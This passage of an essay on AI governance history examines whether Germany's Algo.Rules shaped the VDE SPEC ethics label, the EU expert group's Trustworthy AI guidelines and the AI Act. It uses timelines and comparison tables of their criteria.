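In the nursery program example, the city might let anyone with a justified interest use its feedback channel, which earns an A (0), but send only standard replies, which earns a C (2). The average is 1, so this criterion gets a B. Accountability has two other criteria, record-keeping and human oversight. If the program gets a D (3) and a C (2) for those, the three scores average 2, and the label shows a C for accountability.

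Averaging can hide serious failures. Privacy also has three criteria, and one of them consists of a single question, whether the organisation complies with the GDPR. An organisation that does not comply scores 6 on that criterion, but if it scores 0 on the other two, its average is 2 and it gets a C for privacy. The SPEC provides for indicators so important that a G on one of them fails the whole criterion, but it has no such safeguard for combining criteria into a rating for the value.

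Most of the Algo.Rules have some counterpart among the SPEC's indicators:

| Algo.Rule | Nearest indicators in the SPEC | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Competency | Expertise that users need to judge the results | Applies only where a human makes the final decision |
| 2. Responsibilities | Records naming those responsible for data and development | Nobody has to answer for the system's effects |
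| 3. Goals and impact | Intended use, possible harms, people affected | Little |
| 4. Security | Protection against attacks over the life cycle | Little |
| 5. Labelling | None | No indicator asks whether people know they are dealing with AI |
| 6. Intelligibility | Choice of the most intelligible model, explanations for affected people | Little |
| 7. Manageability | Human takeover, emergency shutdown | No ban on uncontrollable systems |
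| 8. Impact | Monitoring and testing in operation | More about the system's behaviour than its effects on people |
| 9. Complaints | Feedback channel and access to it | Covers the system's characteristics more than single decisions |

The simpler-system clause is recognisable in this indicator, where an A requires the developer to have compared the options, published the evaluation and used the most intelligible model that can do the job. The best grade for access to the feedback channel requires it to be open to everyone with a justified interest, which resembles rule 9's reference to organisations with legitimate interests. Since Puntschuh was in the project group, the Algo.Rules are a plausible source for both. But "legitimate interest" is a common legal phrase, and computer scientists have their own reasons to prefer models they can understand.

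The SPEC drops one of the basic ideas in the Algo.Rules, that systems with stronger effects should be treated more strictly. It describes a product independently of the risk and sets no minimum grade, although companies and governments may set their own. Rule 7's ban on uncontrollable systems does not fit this scheme, because the SPEC only grades products and does not forbid any.

The SPEC, including its long bibliography, mentions neither the Algo.Rules nor the Bertelsmann Stiftung. The foundation still named the rules when it presented the working paper in 2020, so the reference was dropped by April 2022. A company that uses the SPEC applies a method that the foundation helped to create, but would have no reason to know that the Algo.Rules exist.

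### Towards European standards

VDE wanted the SPEC to fit the coming AI Act. The drafters took their definition of an AI system from the European Commission's 2021 proposal and hoped that a rating could help demonstrate compliance. However, a German specification cannot give companies the legal benefit of a harmonised European standard. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for writing those standards for the AI Act.

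Hallensleben is the obvious link. In slides for a 2023 summer school, he placed the group's work alongside a roadmap from a CEN-CENELEC focus group on AI (October 2020), the work of an International Electrotechnical Commission group (July 2021) and the VDE SPEC (Hallensleben, 2023). He evidently saw them as related efforts to make ethics measurable. Listing them together does not establish that the European roadmap used the VCIO model, and any position he has held in JTC 21 would be evidence only of contact.

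Documented influence would require a JTC 21 text that cites the VCIO model or the SPEC, and it is an open question whether one exists. The SPEC dates from 2022, so it cannot show what JTC 21 has since adopted or how far its standards have progressed. The SPEC is still at version 1.0, and VDE still presents it as one of four building blocks for demonstrating trust in AI.

The label is easier to trace in Europe outside the standards bodies. *AI auditing proposal for algo scores* (2024) was written for the expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. It discusses a possible score for algorithms and introduces the label as an existing initiative, attributing it to the AI Ethics Impact Group "at Bertelsmann Stiftung" and describing the six values and the VCIO model. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*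 also lists the group's framework. Both entries are evidence that the rating method spread beyond Germany, but they describe the group's later work, not the Algo.Rules.

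## The EU expert group's guidelines and the AI Act

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group (HLEG) issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, one month after the Algo.Rules. The two texts have a lot in common, but their similarity and order of publication do not establish that the rules were a source for the guidelines. The AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence, later took up the HLEG's ideas, so a link between the rules and the guidelines would also connect the rules to the law.

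### When the guidelines took shape

The HLEG had written most of its text well before April. It published a full draft on 18 December 2018, eleven weeks before the finished Algo.Rules came out. The European Commission's *Stakeholder Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* (2018) first gave the public until 18 January 2019 to comment, then extended the deadline to 1 February because many people had asked for more time. More than 500 comments came in, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

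Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, gave the rest of the timetable in slides for an event at the European Parliament. Members would try to agree on the first two chapters on 14 February and on the third in late February, then finalise the document on 18 and 19 March. The Algo.Rules came out eleven days before the March meeting began. Smuha (2019), who had been the group's coordinator, recalled in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that members argued until the final hour. They disagreed about hypothetical machines with general intelligence or their own moral judgement, which the Algo.Rules do not discuss.

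The Algo.Rules could still have influenced the HLEG's guidelines. The Algo.Rules team ran its own online consultation in late 2018, so a participant could have passed ideas to the HLEG before 1 February. Commission staff also told commenters that feedback would still be welcome after the deadline, and an HLEG member could have brought the finished rules to the March meeting. But the HLEG's draft could just as well have influenced the Algo.Rules. The Algo.Rules team had eleven weeks to read that draft before finishing its own text, while the HLEG had less than two weeks with the finished rules.

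### Late changes and a rare clause

If the HLEG borrowed from the published rules, the borrowing should appear in the changes it made after December. In one of these changes, the final guidelines explained that trust depends on the people and processes around the software as well as on the software itself. The preamble to the Algo.Rules makes much the same point about the "socio-technical context". Smuha, however, attributed the change to critics who had objected that people can trust only other people, so talk of trusting a machine makes no sense.

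The group also added a section on conflicts between principles, writing that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable compromise exists. Rule 7 of the Algo.Rules ends with a similar requirement that people not use a system they cannot keep under control. Smuha again traced the group's addition to the consultation, where commenters had asked what to do when principles clash. On outright bans, the HLEG was moving away from rule 7. Metzinger complained in his March slides that the guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable "red lines".

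The closest match is in the guidelines' assessment list, a set of questions for people who build or use AI. One question is whether developers tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model for the job, which is nearly the same as the rare clause in rule 6. But agreement on the chapter containing the list was scheduled for late February, before the rules came out, and police software developers in North Rhine-Westphalia had acted on the same idea by 2018. If the question was already in the December draft, the HLEG cannot have taken it from the published rules. Comparing the draft and final lists would show whether the match could be more than a similarity.

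### Members, comments and a file on Futurium

By Metzinger's count, 23 of the HLEG's 52 members came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. It remains unclear whether any of them were from the Bertelsmann Stiftung or iRights.Lab.

The Algo.Rules are not among the sources that the expert group's members are known to have used. The members' first theoretical input was a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, another advisory body of the Commission. Smuha's list of other efforts to write AI principles includes the Asilomar Principles, the Montreal Declaration and, for Germany, the two official commissions. It omits the Algo.Rules, although they were several months old when her article went to press. The two groups of drafters did have at least one predecessor in common, since the Asilomar Principles were one of the three codes Rohde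 had analysed for the Algo.Rules.

Some organisations published their comments on the HLEG's draft themselves, including CISPA, a German research centre for information security, in *AI Ethics Consultation* (2019). No comment by the Bertelsmann Stiftung or iRights.Lab is known. The Commission also released a file of comments, but only those whose senders had agreed to publication. A search of that file could therefore confirm that the Bertelsmann Stiftung or iRights.Lab took part, but could not rule it out.

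The one tangible trace of the Algo.Rules in Brussels is a file on the Commission's Futurium platform. It contains the Bertelsmann Stiftung's English text of the rules, in the version of 7 March 2019, and its name includes "molavi", apparently a surname. It is unknown who uploaded the file, when or why. Nobody can have attached this version to a comment during the consultation, because the consultation had already closed on 1 February.

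Futurium hosted the European AI Alliance, a forum with more than 4,000 members, including academics, companies, campaigners and officials. The European Commission says that policy documents, papers and discussions on the forum helped shape the HLEG's later work, but does not name any. The Algo.Rules file could be one of those documents, or it could be something a member posted that nobody at the Commission opened. The upload counts as contact only if the uploader was acting for one of the two organisations.

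### Submissions after the guidelines

The pilot of the assessment list gave the Algo.Rules a better chance, because this time the rules were finished before the HLEG asked for comments. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, organisations could try out the list and give feedback through a survey, interviews or the AI Alliance, where they could also upload examples of good practice. One possible explanation for the Futurium file is that someone uploaded the Algo.Rules as such an example. It is unclear whether either organisation took part in the pilot. The HLEG presented its revised list in July 2020.

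The European Commission's *Weissbuch Zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), the German edition of its White Paper on AI, was published on 19 February 2020 and set out options for a law. The Bertelsmann Stiftung replied in June with *The Urgent Need for Robust Trust* (2020), a five-page paper that makes twelve recommendations and names Carla Hustedt as a contact.

The foundation's submission to the Commission on European rules does not mention the Algo.Rules, although the foundation had published them fifteen months earlier. It may have thought a voluntary code was a poor argument for binding law. The submission instead recommends *From Principles to Practice* twice, for the risk matrix and for the ethics label, so an official who followed up every reference would have started with the rating method.

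Several of the foundation's demands overlap with the Algo.Rules, including labels on algorithmic systems, understandable explanations for the people affected and more training for staff. The Commission had proposed to treat an application as high-risk only if both the sector and the use were risky. The foundation objected that a list of sectors would miss harmful systems in other sectors, and its most specific request was to use the matrix's graded risk classes instead.

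The AI Act takes a similar approach. It bans some practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency from certain others and leaves the rest alone. But the Data Ethics Commission had published its five levels of criticality eight months before the foundation's reply, so the similarity is not evidence of the foundation's influence in particular. The Act does not include the ethics label the foundation requested, only the CE marking, with which a provider declares that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. The foundation also wanted a public register of all public-sector systems with a significant effect on society, but the Act's database is largely confined to high-risk AI.

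The submission is the best documented contact at EU level. There is no known submission by iRights.Lab on the White Paper, or by either organisation to the 2021 consultation on the proposed Act, though the Commission's registers of responses may contain some. Meinungsbarometer.info's *Europa will Künstliche Intelligenzen stärker regulieren* (2021) lists Hustedt as a participant in a debate on EU rules for AI in January 2021, with the MEPs Alexandra Geese and Axel Voss. This is much looser contact than a reply to an official consultation.

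### The three texts compared

The AI Act distinguishes between *providers*, who develop a system, or have one developed, and market it under their own name, and *deployers*, who use a system in their work. A company that sells hiring software is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. The table pairs each of the Algo.Rules with the nearest HLEG requirement and articles of the Act, as amended in 2026.

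| Algo.Rule | Nearest HLEG requirement | Nearest articles of the AI Act | Main difference between the Act and the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Competency | Human agency and oversight, in part | 4 (AI literacy), 26 (deployers' duties) | Article 4 now requires only support for learning |
| 2. Responsibilities | Accountability | 17 (quality management), 26 | Provider and deployer each answer for their own duties, not for all effects |
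| 3. Goals and impact | Accountability (reporting of negative impact) | 9 (risk management), 11 (documentation), 27 (fundamental rights assessment) | Only some deployers must assess the impact on rights |
| 4. Security | Technical robustness and safety | 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Little, for high-risk systems |
| 5. Labelling | Transparency | 50 (transparency), 26 | Covers specified cases, not every algorithmic decision |
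| 6. Intelligibility | Transparency (explainability) | 13 (information for deployers), 86 (right to an explanation) | No duty to consider a simpler system |
| 7. Manageability | Human agency and oversight | 14 (human oversight) | Stricter, since no one may market a high-risk system that fails |
| 8. Impact monitoring | Accountability (auditability) | 72 (monitoring after sale) | Checks compliance with the law, not whether the system achieves its goals |
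| 9. Complaints | Accountability (redress) | 85 (complaints), 86 | Complaints go to an authority, not to the operator |

All nine Algo.Rules fit under four of the HLEG's seven requirements. The other three requirements are privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; and societal and environmental well-being. These are the most concerned with what a good outcome is, a subject the Algo.Rules drafters chose to leave out. If the HLEG had started from the Algo.Rules, it would have needed another source for these three. According to Smuha, the group started from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law, from which it derived four principles and then the seven requirements.

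The Algo.Rules and the AI Act both cover complaints, but they differ on who receives them and who can ask for an explanation. Under rule 9, an applicant rejected by hiring software can complain to the employer, and an organisation can ask for an explanation on the applicant's behalf. Under Article 85 of the Act, the applicant or an organisation can complain to the market surveillance authority if they believe someone has broken the law. Article 86 gives the applicant, but not an organisation, a right to an explanation from the employer.

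The Act is more detailed than rule 3 on impact assessment. According to Kilian (2024), who wrote to the Bundestag's digital committee for an association of AI companies, Article 27 requires a deployer to set out how humans will oversee the system, what risks it poses to the people affected, and what the deployer will do if one of those risks occurs. Rule 3 does not require a plan for responding to harm, but rule 8 requires the operator to find the cause of any harm and adapt the system.

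Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced this to taking measures that support the development of such knowledge. Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason. The change moved Article 4 further from rule 1 of the Algo.Rules, which still requires the expertise itself.

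The Omnibus also postponed many of the duties in the table, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission may also limit some duties for these products where other EU law protects people equally well.

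### Binding law with a narrower scope

The AI Act differs too much in scope from the Algo.Rules to be a version of them backed by fines. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current definition of an AI system. The decisive element is that the system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software that only carries out rules written by people falls outside the definition.

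The Algo.Rules apply to some programs that the AI Act does not cover. If an employer sorts job applications with a model trained on the records of past employees, both apply. If it uses a program that awards three points for a degree and one for each year of experience, then rejects everyone below ten, only the Algo.Rules apply, although either program can shut the same person out of a job.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung had argued against this gap. The first of its twelve recommendations was to include rule-based systems, because technically simple software can strongly affect people's lives. This was the foundation's most distinctive position and the one closest to the Algo.Rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal might have gone some way towards it, since it listed logic-based and statistical methods among the techniques that count as AI, but Parliament and the member states later dropped the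 list, and the foundation's position did not prevail.

Like the Data Ethics Commission, the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while the Algo.Rules base a system's importance on any strong effect it has. Most of the Act's duties depend on whether the law lists a particular use, so an unlisted system may face few or none of them even if it affects millions of people.

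### Influence that is on record

The HLEG's effect on the AI Act is an example of documented influence. According to the Commission, the group's seven requirements were guiding its forthcoming AI legislation, and the group's recommendations were a resource for the White Paper. Those recommendations, from June 2019, asked policymakers to consider turning parts of the HLEG's guidelines into binding duties, including traceability, auditability and oversight before use. Recital 27 of the AI Act names the 2019 guidelines and goes through each of their seven principles. A recital is not binding on its own, but lawmakers included this one to explain their reasoning.

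The German Data Ethics Commission's call for five levels of regulation also appears in the European Commission's White Paper. This does not prove that the AI Act's risk classes came from Germany, because the White Paper itself proposed a simpler division into high-risk applications and all others.

The political push for a law also had causes that did not depend on a German code of conduct. In *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, Ruschemeier and Bareis interpret the Act as a reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms.

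The HLEG or the Data Ethics Commission could in principle have carried ideas from the Algo.Rules into the AI Act without anyone in Brussels knowing their origin. The HLEG's influence on the Act is well documented, but no known record shows that its members read the Algo.Rules, and what looks like borrowing has other explanations. The only evidence that the Data Ethics Commission drew on the rules is that its scheme resembles them.

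The foundation's White Paper submission also cites a study of the limits that data protection law sets for automated decisions, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung had commissioned from Mario Martini, a member of the Data Ethics Commission. The study came out in January 2020, three months after the commission's opinion, so the published version cannot have been a source for the opinion. Martini may well have been working for the foundation while the commission was still sitting, which would be another contact between the two, but a study on this subject would not have required him to use the Algo.Rules.
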